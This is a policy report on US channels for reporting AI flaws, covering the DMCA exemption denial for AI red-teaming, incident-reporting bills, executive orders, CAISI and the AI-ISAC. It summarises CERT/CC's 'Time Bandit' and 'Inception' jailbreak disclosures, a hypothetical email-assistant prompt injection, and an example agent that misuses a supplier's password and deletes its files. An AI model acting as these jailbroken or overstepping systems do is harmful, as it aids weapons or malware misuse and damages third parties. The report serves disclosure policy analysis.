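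The Justice Department showed "some support" for the bias proposal, Karpan (2024) reported in *Clarify DMCA Carveout For AI Research, DOJ Says*. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency went further and backed an exemption, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, still recommended against it in October 2024.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains the Register of Copyrights' reasoning. She accepted "AI trustworthiness research" as a coherent category. One study in the record had tested jailbreaks on thirteen forbidden subjects, from malware to health advice, and the researchers' techniques did not seem to vary much by subject. She also found that the research itself probably didn't infringe copyright.

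But she concluded that section 1201 wasn't causing the researchers' problems, for two reasons. First, the problems came from companies' control over their own online services. Researchers complained of account requirements, limits on the number of requests and the threat of suspension, all of which a company could impose whatever copyright law allowed. Second, the research they described was unlikely to fall under section 1201. It was also unclear whether a person typing prompts into an online chatbot ever gained access to a copyrighted program.

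The Register stressed that denials in the proceeding were not judgments on the merits of the activity. The Librarian adopted the Register's recommendations in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that the Office clarified the law but did not grant an exemption. Breaking encryption to study bias probably remains illegal, and some techniques may also violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Some security professionals were too optimistic about the denial. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, quotes Casey Ellis, founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, who thought that good-faith researchers could now use the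 techniques the Register had discussed without fear of reprisal.

### Permission to test and protection for sharing

Even if the Librarian had granted the exemption, it would have removed only the copyright risk of testing. The developer could still have closed a researcher's account or sued for breach of contract. A researcher who had signed a nondisclosure agreement would still have needed the developer's consent to share findings with anyone else.

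The 2015 Information Sharing Act applies later, when someone shares what they know. Its definition of a "private entity" includes any person, so it can cover individual researchers as well as companies. But it doesn't give them permission to probe other people's systems. If a researcher breaks into a company's server to demonstrate a flaw and then reports it, the report may well be a cyber threat indicator, but that doesn't make the break-in lawful.

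For flaw C the position is roughly the reverse. A researcher who asks a chatbot the same medical question a thousand times probably doesn't violate section 1201, though the developer may object to the volume of requests. If the researcher then sends the results to a federal agency, the Act doesn't protect that report. Researchers may care less about this gap than companies do. A company worries that its admissions will reach regulators and competitors or be used in lawsuits, while a researcher is more likely to worry about losing access to the model. To get reports from both, a federal channel would need to address both sets of concerns.

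### Bills to collect safety reports

Four bills in 2024 and 2026 would have created federal systems for AI reports or taken steps toward them. All four covered safety in some form, and none appears to have become law.

| Bill | Introduced | Subject of reports | Who would report | Last known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (S. 4230) | May 2024 | Security vulnerabilities; security and safety incidents | Anyone, voluntarily | Died in January 2025 |
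| AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720) | September 2024 | Security vulnerabilities; possible tracking of security and safety incidents | Anyone, voluntarily | House committee approval |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | June 2026 | Security and safety flaws | Anyone, voluntarily | House committee approval |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | June 2026 | Loss of control, theft of models, dangerous capabilities | Designated developers, under penalty | Introduced |

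Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which treated security and safety separately but would have collected reports of both. The bill would have added security vulnerabilities to the existing CVE Program and National Vulnerability Database as far as practicable. NIST, working with CISA, would also have built a public database of incidents, to which companies, academics and civil society groups could report confidentially.

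The bill defined a safety incident as an event that raises the risk of physical or psychological harm, or of danger to life, health, property or the environment. This definition would cover the harmful dose in flaw C and the deleted files in flaw D. It would probably cover flaw B even if nobody had yet built a weapon, since the event only has to increase the risk. Discriminatory career advice would be harder to include unless it caused psychological harm. The bill directed NIST to select material risks rather than list every complaint, and to give priority to critical infrastructure, severe harm and widely used systems.

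Warner and Tillis noted in their bill summary, *The Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, that incident reporting had helped create safety cultures in industries such as aviation. The Senate bill never left committee, and BillTrack50 (2024) lists it as dead on January 3, 2025.

The *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024), from Representatives Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, was more cautious about safety. It would have added AI security vulnerabilities to NIST's database but only required the agency to study whether voluntary incident reporting was needed. The text the House Science Committee (2024) considered made the study depend on available funding and limited it to "substantial" incidents. The committee approved the bill by voice vote five days after its introduction, and Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement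 Act* (2024) lists no later action.

Ross and Beyer introduced a broader bill in 2026 with a different Republican co-sponsor, Jeff Hurd. Their *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would require NIST to create a national database of AI flaws or adapt an existing one. NIST could run the database itself or choose a university or research institution to run it.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviors that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw need not involve malicious intent or actual harm. All four example flaws meet this definition, including a discriminatory answer that breaks an unwritten rule against bias. NIST would still have to set criteria for what goes into the database.

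The committee approved the bill without dissent in June 2026, so support for collecting safety reports had survived the change of administration, at least in that committee. But the substitute doesn't protect people who report flaws from lawsuits or require anyone to warn other developers. It supports work on disclosure norms and would give NIST three years to report to Congress on progress.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a stricter approach in the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Developers whose models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety would have seven days to report certain events and capabilities to the Commerce Department. These include signs that a model is evading oversight or gaining unauthorized access to systems, the theft of model weights, and abilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons.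 Developers would also have to report cases in which only luck prevented serious harm. Violations could bring penalties of up to $2 million, with each day counting as a separate offense.

Flaw D could qualify if a designated developer learned that its agent had used the supplier's password without permission and the agent was in real use. Flaw B could qualify if the jailbreak showed that the model could give serious help with weapons. It is less clear whether flaw A would qualify, because the attacker, not the model, starts the intrusion. Flaw C would normally fall outside the listed subjects.

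Like the reporting duty that Trump revoked in January 2025, Moran's bill would require developers of powerful models to send the Commerce Department reports focused on severe risks. But it would cover events after release as well as test results, and it would rest on a new statute instead of the Defense Production Act. It also has stronger protections than the voluntary-reporting bills. Reports would be exempt from public-records requests, and governments couldn't use them to regulate the developer or bring enforcement actions against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use a report to respond to a danger, and the developer would remain liable for harm that others could prove independently.

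Earlier that month, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had included a similar duty to report critical safety incidents in a discussion draft of a much larger AI bill. Moran thought a separate reporting bill might have a better chance of bipartisan support, according to PYMNTS.

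## January to June 2025: what the new administration ended and what continued

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, which ended the requirement that large developers report red-team results to the Commerce Department. Over the next five months, his administration closed a council in which companies and agencies had discussed threats to infrastructure, and removed "safety" from the AI Safety Institute's name. But it kept an instruction from Biden's last week in office that three departments manage AI vulnerabilities through their existing procedures. During the same period, CERT/CC, which is largely federally funded, published two notes on chatbot jailbreaks, one of which it had started under Biden.

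### The end of the reporting duty

Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). In his introduction, Trump objected to Biden's policies on diversity, the border and climate but didn't mention AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported in 2026 that he had called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

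The revocation canceled the Commerce Department's instructions to collect red-team results, plans for large training runs and details of big computing clusters. If a developer's testers found in February 2025 that its newest and largest model would help a stranger make a biological weapon, there was no longer a presidential order telling Commerce to require a report of that finding.

The law behind the duty, section 705 of the Defense Production Act, was unaffected. Trump had withdrawn an instruction to use the section for AI, so a later president could probably restore a similar duty with a new order, without going to Congress.

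It is harder to judge how much reporting the revocation stopped. Commerce had sent out its survey only once, in January 2024, and its rule for quarterly reports was still a proposal. The revocation therefore mostly stopped reports that companies would have had to make later, as more models passed the computing threshold. Trump gave no instructions about the answers Commerce already held. The Act's confidentiality clause still applied to them, so other developers were no more likely than before to learn of dangerous test results.

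Biden's definition of AI red-teaming, which covered harmful and discriminatory outputs, stopped being presidential policy when the order was revoked. NIST and CISA had already copied the definition into their own documents, and the revocation did not remove it from them.

Trump also ordered a review of everything agencies had done under the 78 revoked documents, so that officials could rescind, replace or amend it. The review covered NIST's Generative AI Profile and the Department of Health and Human Services program that tracked harmful incidents involving AI in health care. Separately, he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind. Biden's memoranda included the October 2024 document that served as AISI's charter. The institute therefore kept its formal role for the time being, but could lose it if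 that memorandum was rescinded.

Trump's list of revoked orders did not include Executive Order 14144, a cybersecurity order that Biden signed on January 16 and that is important for the handling of AI vulnerabilities. The list ends with Executive Order 14143, signed the same day. The cybersecurity order stayed in force, and Trump amended it in June.

### Executive Order 14179

Three days after the revocation, Trump signed a short order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy, in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order required three of Trump's advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's AI order, and to identify any that conflicted with the new aim or might hinder it.

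Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. Where that would take time, they had to grant companies whatever exemptions the old rules permitted. The three advisers were different people from the two officials assigned the review ordered on January 20, so two groups in the White House now had to examine much the same material.

What happened to a channel for reporting AI flaws depended on how officials applied the test. They could easily count a compulsory report as an obstacle, because it takes staff time and may expose a company's plans, but a voluntary guide on vulnerability disclosure is harder to describe that way. The order listed national security among its aims, which gave officials a reason to keep work on weapons, cyberattacks and espionage. The text gave no comparable protection to work on discrimination, unless reviewers chose to read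 "human flourishing" as covering it.

After the revocation, Lawfare predicted that any new AI order would probably omit safeguards on privacy, misinformation and bias. Executive Order 14179 contains no such safeguards, but Trump did write in it that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This complaint is about output and doesn't depend on an attacker or a break-in, so it resembles flaw C, the discriminatory answer to an ordinary question, more than anything in CISA's playbook.

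The new administration was still concerned with AI flaws beyond security, but it objected to different behavior than Biden's had. The order set up no procedure for reporting politically slanted answers, just as Biden's had set up none for the public to report discriminatory ones. Either procedure would have faced the same practical difficulty, because a single bad answer proves little and somebody has to decide what an unbiased model would have answered.

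The order also called for an AI action plan within 180 days, so for most of the first half of 2025, agencies knew which of Biden's policies were under review but not what would replace them.

### AISI's new name and the end of an advisory council

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the main government contact for companies that wanted their commercial AI systems tested. CAISI was to focus on demonstrable risks, such as risks to cybersecurity and from biological and chemical weapons. It would also examine AI systems from adversary countries, partly to look for hidden malicious features.

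The AI Action Plan gave CAISI similar duties a month later. Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists evaluating advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. CAISI was also to assess foreign systems for security vulnerabilities and check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's censorship and talking points.

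CAISI's duties changed less than its new name suggests. Biden's memorandum had already put national security first and treated privacy, discrimination and personal safety as secondary. CAISI's remit left out those secondary subjects. The center might still find a weapons jailbreak like flaw B in its own tests, but a chatbot's harmful medical advice was now far outside its remit. The check on Chinese models is the exception, because it concerns the answers ordinary users get from a model.

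The institute tested models and advised their developers as AISI, and it continued that work under its new name, CAISI. In both December 2024 and July 2025, it had no official inbox where an outside researcher could report a jailbreak.

The Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council in March 2025. The council let companies that run power grids, banks, hospitals and other essential services meet officials in private, exempt from the open-meeting rules that normally apply to federal advisory committees. It covered infrastructure security in general, so AI would have been one topic among many.

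After the closure, a company could still email CISA about an attack on an AI system, and at that point the 2015 Information Sharing Act still protected such reports if they qualified. But companies lost a setting for discussions around the reports. A hospital group and a chatbot developer, for example, might want to work out with officials how to warn each other about attacks through a shared product. They could still arrange this privately, but their lawyers would have had more reason to worry about how the meetings were set up. The closure therefore affected AI reports only indirectly. It would have hindered discussions of security, which was the council's purpose, but hardly any discussions of harmful model behavior.

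### Biden's AI vulnerability clause, kept and postponed

Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) contained a short clause on flaws in AI itself. The secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence had 150 days, until June 15, 2025, to bring the "management of AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing procedures for handling vulnerabilities. This included tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and sharing indicators of compromise for AI systems, which are traces that an attack leaves behind, such as a malicious file or a suspicious internet address.

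Trump amended the order nine days before that date, in *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), also known as Executive Order 14306. He kept the clause almost word for word but moved the deadline to November 1, 2025. He also told the three officials to coordinate with the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, in addition to the White House budget office, which Biden had already named.

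Much of the surrounding section went:

| AI provision in Biden's order of January 16, 2025 | After Trump's order of June 6, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Manage AI software vulnerabilities through existing procedures | Kept, due November 1 |
| Open existing cyber defense datasets to academic researchers | Kept, due November 1 |
| Give priority to funding for new labeled datasets | Dropped |
| Give priority to research on secure AI design, the security of AI coding tools, human-AI cooperation in cyber defense, and recovery from AI incidents | Dropped |
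| Pilot the use of AI to defend energy infrastructure | Dropped |
| Set up a Defense Department program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense | Dropped |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) described the order as turning AI cybersecurity toward "identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship". It also accused the Biden administration of trying to sneak "problematic and distracting issues" into cybersecurity policy just before it left office. A&O Shearman, another law firm, links the censorship line to the discontinued research.

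That description is hard to match with either text. None of the research Trump dropped concerned political speech or content moderation. Two of the four topics, designing secure AI systems and recovering from incidents that involve them, would have helped people manage vulnerabilities. The clause that does deal with vulnerabilities came from Biden's order, which the fact sheet criticized. Trump may have had good reasons to cut the research, such as cost or a preference for leaving technical choices to departments. But the section was already about security, not model output, before he amended it.

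The clause is also narrow. It tells three parts of the government to change their own procedures and doesn't require companies to report anything. It doesn't give outside researchers a new place to send reports, although CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, already accepted reports from them. Both versions of the order largely exempt national security systems, the computers used for intelligence, military command and similar work, so many of the most sensitive systems at the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies fall outside the clause.

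Flaw A, the email assistant that runs an attacker's code, fits best. If a federal office used such an assistant, its security team would record the weakness as it records others, look for signs of attack and share them with other agencies. Flaw D, the agent that deletes a supplier's files, could fit if the department treated the agent's excessive permissions as a software vulnerability, or the misused password as a compromise. Flaw C fits neither term. Whether a jailbreak counts is again uncertain. "Compromise" usually means that an attacker has got into a system, and a user who talks a chatbot into giving weapons instructions hasn't done that.

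The phrase "existing processes" also meant that each department could apply to AI the definition of a vulnerability it already used, whether broad or narrow. The clause does not direct departments to publish the procedures they adopt, so an outsider would have trouble learning which definition a department had chosen.

Trump also kept a part of Biden's order that relates indirectly to AI flaws. He told NIST to publish a preliminary update of its Secure Software Development Framework by December 1, 2025, and a final version within 120 days after that. The instruction doesn't mention models, but NIST's supplement on generative AI, SP 800-218A, builds on the framework and recommends that developers include model vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies. The supplement is more useful if NIST keeps the framework up to date.

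### Time Bandit

While the White House was reviewing policy, CERT/CC was handling a ChatGPT jailbreak reported by Dave Kuszmar. On January 30, 2025, ten days after the inauguration, it published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (CERT/CC, 2025). The jailbreak was nicknamed "Time Bandit" because it worked by confusing the model about the historical period under discussion.

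Kuszmar discovered the jailbreak in November 2024, according to SC Media, and tried without success to reach OpenAI directly. OpenAI referred him to Bugcrowd, the company that runs its bug bounty platform. He thought the material too sensitive to give to a third party, according to an article from the security news site BleepingComputer that Digitpatrox reposted. He then contacted CISA, the FBI and other agencies and got no help. *ChatGPT*, an article on the German technology site heise online, also reports that the American authorities showed no interest.

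BleepingComputer wrote to OpenAI on Kuszmar's behalf in December and got no response. It then referred him to VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to take reports and talk to vendors, and through it he reached OpenAI. All three accounts are based on BleepingComputer's reporting, which relied on Kuszmar for the part about the agencies. If he was right, CISA failed to direct him to a coordinator whose work it sponsors. These events took place in the last weeks of the Biden administration, a year after CISA had promised in its roadmap to show how AI vulnerabilities fit into coordinated disclosure.

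Once CERT/CC had the case, it followed the same process as for a software flaw. It notified OpenAI on December 16 and published 45 days later, the usual waiting period under its disclosure policy. The change of president during those 45 days seems to have made no difference.

CERT/CC's staff tested the jailbreak before publishing. Several times in a row, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt and displayed a notice that it violated the usage policies, then answered it anyway. The repeated results show that this was not a one-off error and that one part of the product had flagged the request while another part still answered it. One version of the jailbreak worked without logging in, and the other, which used ChatGPT's search function, required an account.

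An OpenAI spokesperson thanked the reporter and said the company was working to make its models more robust against exploits, including jailbreaks, while keeping them useful. CERT/CC recorded that OpenAI had mitigated the vulnerability. OpenAI did not dispute the word "vulnerability", at least in the statement that CERT/CC published.

### The April note

Kuszmar also reported one of the two jailbreaks described in a note that the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) published on April 25, 2025. His jailbreak, called "Inception", relied on fictional scenarios. Jacob Liddle reported the other. Inception worked on eight services and Liddle's jailbreak on seven of those, with nearly the same wording each time. CERT/CC took this as a sign of a systemic weakness in popular AI systems.

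The record was less clear when several vendors were involved. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected service but doesn't list Microsoft as a vendor, so the page doesn't show whether anyone notified the company. It also lists DeepSeek as an affected service but gives its vendor status as "Not Affected", presumably because DeepSeek had disputed that the jailbreak was a vulnerability. The other six vendors have the status "Unknown", although CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had changed their services.

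Customers of ordinary software use that status to decide whether they need to install a fix. Chatbot customers had nothing to install, because the developers ran the services and could change them at any time, as OpenAI had done in January. The note was more useful to the developers and to businesses deciding how far to rely on a chatbot's refusals.

It was also useful because no developer had to warn the others. If Kuszmar had found Inception in one product and its maker had quietly blocked it, the other seven services might have remained vulnerable.

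### Jailbreaks as a kind of vulnerability

CERT/CC did not explain in either note why it had accepted the case, so its reasons have to be inferred from how it described the harm. In January it described an attacker exploiting a vulnerability to get around the developer's "security and safety guidelines", and it used nearly the same phrase in April. CERT/CC's general guidance on disclosure defines a vulnerability as conditions or behaviors that let someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. A developer's rules about what its model may answer can be read as such a policy, so a coordinator using this definition can accept jailbreak reports more easily than one that considers only confidentiality, integrity and availability.

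Some of the harms CERT/CC listed were security harms. Both notes mention weapons and drugs, but also phishing emails and malware, which criminals use to break into other people's systems. CERT/CC added that an attacker could use a chatbot as a proxy to hide their activity behind a legitimate service. It also stressed that, although one person with a jailbreak may do little damage, a determined group could automate the jailbreak and cause harm at scale.

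These reasons apply to most jailbreaks that work reliably, but not to flaw C. An ordinary user who asks an ordinary question and is told to take a harmful dose of medicine has not bypassed anything, and no attacker stands to gain. CERT/CC's definition requires the violation of a security policy. The answer arguably violates an implicit policy that the model shouldn't injure people, but neither note uses "security policy" that broadly.

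CERT/CC also did not treat jailbreaks exactly like other vulnerabilities. It gave each of the two notes its own reference number, but neither lists a CVE number. CERT/CC coordinated the response, allowed a private period for repairs and warned the public, all without an entry in the worldwide CVE catalog. This arrangement would address much of NVIDIA's objection to CVE numbers for models.

### A standing channel or an exception

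The two notes arguably show that the channel for reporting AI flaws was still open. CERT/CC published them within three months of each other, under its ordinary procedure and with ordinary reference numbers. Both carry the line "Sponsored by CISA", and in the machine-readable copy of the April note CERT/CC gives its authority as "under DHS/CISA". Neither CISA nor the White House seems to have stopped the second note, though by April Trump had been in office for three months and had made his dislike of Biden's AI policy plain. CERT/CC was also prepared for this work, since its parent body, the Software Engineering Institute, had set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023, although neither note mentions the team.

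The argument against this is that few people were involved. Kuszmar reported two of the three jailbreaks, and the same CERT/CC analyst, Christopher Cullen, wrote both notes. Kuszmar had needed weeks and a journalist's help to find VINCE the first time, but by the spring he knew where to go. CERT/CC might well have accepted many more jailbreaks if other finders had known that was possible. It is just as possible that it accepted these because they were unusually reliable and, in the April case, unusually widespread. The two notes can't settle this because they don't include a count of the jailbreak reports that CERT/CC received and declined.

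On balance, the two notes show that CERT/CC accepted jailbreak reports case by case, which is more than the playbook offered. In the first half of 2025, a person with flaw B and good evidence had a realistic chance of having CERT/CC consider the report, under either president. But both notes describe a user who deliberately defeats a safeguard. A channel for harmful model behavior in general would also have to take reports from people who haven't tried to defeat one, such as a nurse who notices that a chatbot keeps getting a dose wrong. CISA's playbook had already excluded reports like hers on January 14, while Biden was still in office. For her, the change of administration removed a few broad definitions and cast doubt on a health department program.

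## July 2025: the AI Action Plan and the proposed AI-ISAC

The White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, six months after Trump ordered it. The plan proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI security threats, the AI-ISAC, and recommended that agencies share the AI vulnerabilities they already knew of with companies. It gave outside researchers no new way to report a flaw, and it left it mostly to government testers and buyers to deal with harmful model behavior. Seventeen months later, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) does not appear to have opened the AI-ISAC.

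### Six recommendations on vulnerabilities and incidents

The Plan is a policy document, not a law or an executive order. It runs to 28 pages and contains more than 90 policy goals, by the count in the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*. Most sections end with a list of "recommended policy actions", usually with the agencies that should carry them out. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, contains six that deal directly with AI vulnerabilities or incidents:

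| Recommendation | Who would carry it out | Who would benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Set up an AI-ISAC | DHS, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Critical infrastructure sectors |
| Issue guidance on fixing and responding to AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats | DHS | Companies |
| Share AI vulnerabilities that federal agencies know about | No lead agency | Companies, "as appropriate" |
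| Include AI in the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams | NIST, including CAISI, with industry | Response teams |
| Add AI to CISA's incident and vulnerability response playbooks | No lead agency | Federal agencies |
| Encourage responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information | The Defense Department, DHS and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Not specified |

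None of the six has a deadline. Akin reported that Michael Kratsios, whose White House science office led work on the Plan, expected agencies to carry out its policies within six to twelve months. That would have meant July 2026 at the latest.

The White House described the AI-ISAC in one sentence. The center would help critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, water, banking and health care, share information about threats to AI security. The sentence doesn't specify who could join, who would pay, or whether AI developers would be members alongside power companies and hospitals. It also doesn't mention legal protection, so members would presumably have had to rely on the 2015 Information Sharing Act, as companies do when they report under CISA's playbook.

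The AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector, as Cybersecurity Dive noted in February 2026. The publication expected AI companies to exchange threat information through the center and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. Only the vulnerabilities are AI flaws, because in the phishing and malware cases someone uses AI to attack ordinary systems, and the AI may be working as its developer intended.

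Under the recommendation on known vulnerabilities, agencies would share information with companies. Suppose a federal department uses the email assistant in flaw A, and its security staff discover that hidden instructions can make the assistant run an attacker's code. The Plan calls for agencies to use "existing cyber vulnerability sharing mechanisms", so the department might report the flaw through coordinated disclosure, and CISA might then alert other customers. Biden's reporting duty had lacked this step. But agencies would share findings only "as appropriate", so an agency could keep one to itself, and without a lead agency it is unclear who would notice.

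The response playbooks guide federal agencies, unlike the collaboration playbook that CISA published for companies in January 2025. The White House wanted to require each agency's chief information security officer to consult others about AI, including the chief AI officer, the senior privacy official and CAISI, as appropriate. This might help with a flaw that a security team would otherwise dismiss. If a department's chatbot started giving wrong advice, for example, the chief AI officer would be more likely than a network specialist to know whether the model had changed.

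The recommendation to "encourage" responsible sharing is the vaguest of the six. The White House linked it to the AI vulnerability clause in Trump's June 2025 cybersecurity order but didn't specify who should share with whom.

### Outside researchers and harm without an attacker

The Plan contains no reporting form, no public contact point and no promise of legal protection for people who test AI systems on their own initiative. Its instruction to share known vulnerabilities applies only once an agency has learned of them. Dave Kuszmar, who says he got no help from federal agencies with the Time Bandit jailbreak, would have been no better off under these recommendations.

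The plan's nearest thing to an invitation to outside researchers is a proposed hackathon. The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, the National Science Foundation and academic partners would recruit talented people from American universities to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". Only the last of these is specifically about security, and "use control" could well include attempts to jailbreak a model. But the hackathon wouldn't provide a standing channel for reports, so a researcher who found a flaw a month later would still have to look elsewhere for a way to report it. The proposal also doesn't cover what should happen to the flaws that participants find.

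The White House did consider failures that involve no attacker. It introduced the recommendations on incident response by arguing for plans to limit damage to critical services or infrastructure "if systems fail". It also wanted AI systems in safety-critical uses to detect "performance shifts" as well as possible malicious activity. Elsewhere in the Plan, it acknowledged that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model's behavior hard to predict.

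These passages describe harmful model behavior fairly well, but the recommended actions are narrower. For unpredictable models, the White House recommended research into how models work and how to control them. For failures, it recommended adding AI to the standards and playbooks that cyber response teams use. An agency could use a revised playbook to deal with a malfunction, but the White House did not ask hospitals or chatbot users to report malfunctions anywhere in the Plan.

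### The wording and the four example flaws

Almost every relevant phrase covers Flaw A. Hidden instructions that take over an email assistant are an AI-specific vulnerability, and a warning about them is AI-security threat information. But the AI-ISAC would serve critical infrastructure, so an accounting firm with the same assistant might have to wait for a public alert or DHS's general guidance.

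Whether the Plan covers flaw B, the jailbreak that yields weapons instructions, depends on a term that the White House didn't define. The Plan's examples of attacks on AI are data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), adversarial examples and privacy attacks. Agencies are supposed to use existing mechanisms, so they would inherit each mechanism's definition. CERT/CC had already published two notes on jailbreaks that year, so a federal agency that knew of a serious jailbreak could reasonably have reported it to CERT/CC.

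CAISI, whose job includes testing models for weapons risks, is the agency most likely to know of an AI vulnerability. Read literally, the Plan's recommendation to share known AI vulnerabilities would apply to a jailbreak that CAISI found in one company's model and that might work on others. The White House did not connect the recommendation to CAISI's testing, and developers might be less willing to cooperate with CAISI if it passed its findings to their competitors. Still, a future official who wanted CAISI to warn the industry could cite the Plan.

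The Plan almost entirely omits Flaw C, the discriminatory or dangerous answer to an ordinary question. A hospital chatbot that repeatedly recommends a harmful dose is arguably a failing system in a critical service, so response plans could cover it and include a procedure for switching it off. But the Plan would give the hospital no reason to tell other hospitals through the AI-ISAC, because a wrong dose isn't a security threat. Even the Plan's language on failures doesn't cover discriminatory career advice.

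The response to flaw D, the agent that deletes a supplier's files, would depend largely on who operates the agent. If a federal department does, its security officer could use a revised playbook to bring in the chief AI officer and CAISI, who might work out why the agent exceeded its instructions. A private operator would have only DHS's guidance to companies, which would cover the flaw only if DHS decided that an agent exceeding its instructions was a vulnerability.

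### Model behavior as a subject for testing and purchasing

The White House addressed model behavior directly in other parts of the Plan, such as those on CAISI's evaluations of frontier models for national security risks and its checks on Chinese models. CAISI later renegotiated its testing agreements with developers to reflect the Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

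In both kinds of evaluation, government testers look for the behavior themselves. The results might reach a developer or the public, but the recommendations don't provide for reports from anyone else. The Plan also calls for at least two meetings a year at which agencies and researchers would share lessons about how to evaluate models, rather than about particular flaws.

The Plan does propose sharing information about dangerous conduct in one field outside cybersecurity. Companies that make synthetic DNA would exchange data to identify fraudulent or malicious customers. If someone jailbroke a chatbot, got instructions for a biological weapon and ordered the DNA, one supplier could warn another about the customer. The Plan doesn't include a matching proposal for the chatbot's developer to warn other developers about the prompt.

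The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's guidance never created a reporting channel, but the change could affect which flaws companies look for. NIST's Generative AI Profile, which builds on the framework, lists misinformation and harmful bias among its twelve risks. If NIST revised the profile in the same way, a company that followed it would have less reason to record discriminatory answers, even if the advice on incident reports stayed the same.

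Political bias received more attention. On the same day, Trump signed an order on "woke AI" that directs agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Developers may comply by releasing information such as a model's evaluations, according to the House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). The government would then learn something about how the models answer ordinary questions, which is more than the Plan's security channels would collect. But the information would come from the companies selling the models, and members of the public who caught a model giving a slanted or discriminatory answer would have no part in the process.

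### Support for the AI-ISAC and doubts about capacity

Policy researchers generally welcomed the security recommendations. In staff reactions published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Joe O'Brien was glad to see the AI-ISAC and the planned DHS guidance, and noted that the institute had earlier called for a "nervous system" in government for AI threats. Christopher Covino thought early attention to security could spare AI the problems of traditional software, whose makers had put features ahead of security for years.

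The Plan would improve the procedures of individual agencies, but Covino also wanted a group to coordinate the federal response when a serious AI incident affected several parts of the economy at once. The group would be modeled on the existing one for cyberattacks. A weakness in a popular model could cause that kind of incident, because banks, hospitals and utilities may all have built products on that model.

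Another IAPS researcher, Oscar Delaney, found the Plan relatively light on transparency from American developers. He suggested whistleblower protection as a simple remedy and pointed to a bill in Congress that would create legally protected channels for reporting imminent AI risks. A company decides what it tells an ISAC, but an employee could use such a channel to report a dangerous test result that the company preferred to keep quiet.

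In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the legal think tank LawAI, Bullock (2025) praised the call for better incident response because it makes the country more resilient "without directly burdening innovation". That is probably part of why it suited an administration opposed to new rules for developers. But responders who can't require reports depend on companies to volunteer them.

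Nearly all commentators worried about how the Plan would be implemented. R Street thought the outcome would depend on "the rigor of our follow-through". Jenny Marron of IAPS noted that the three executive orders Trump signed alongside the Plan all promoted AI development and none dealt with its security recommendations. She doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets and staffs could carry out all their tasks under the Plan. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2025 that layoffs at CISA could make it harder to manage a project like the AI-ISAC, and that CAISI had struggled as NIST lost AI and cyber researchers.

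### The case for using existing centers

IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's ISAC, made the main objection to the AI-ISAC itself. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued that the government didn't need a new center. Attackers use many methods, from phishing to custom malware, and no method has its own ISAC. Part of an ISAC's job is to look at all the threats its members face and tell them which matter most.

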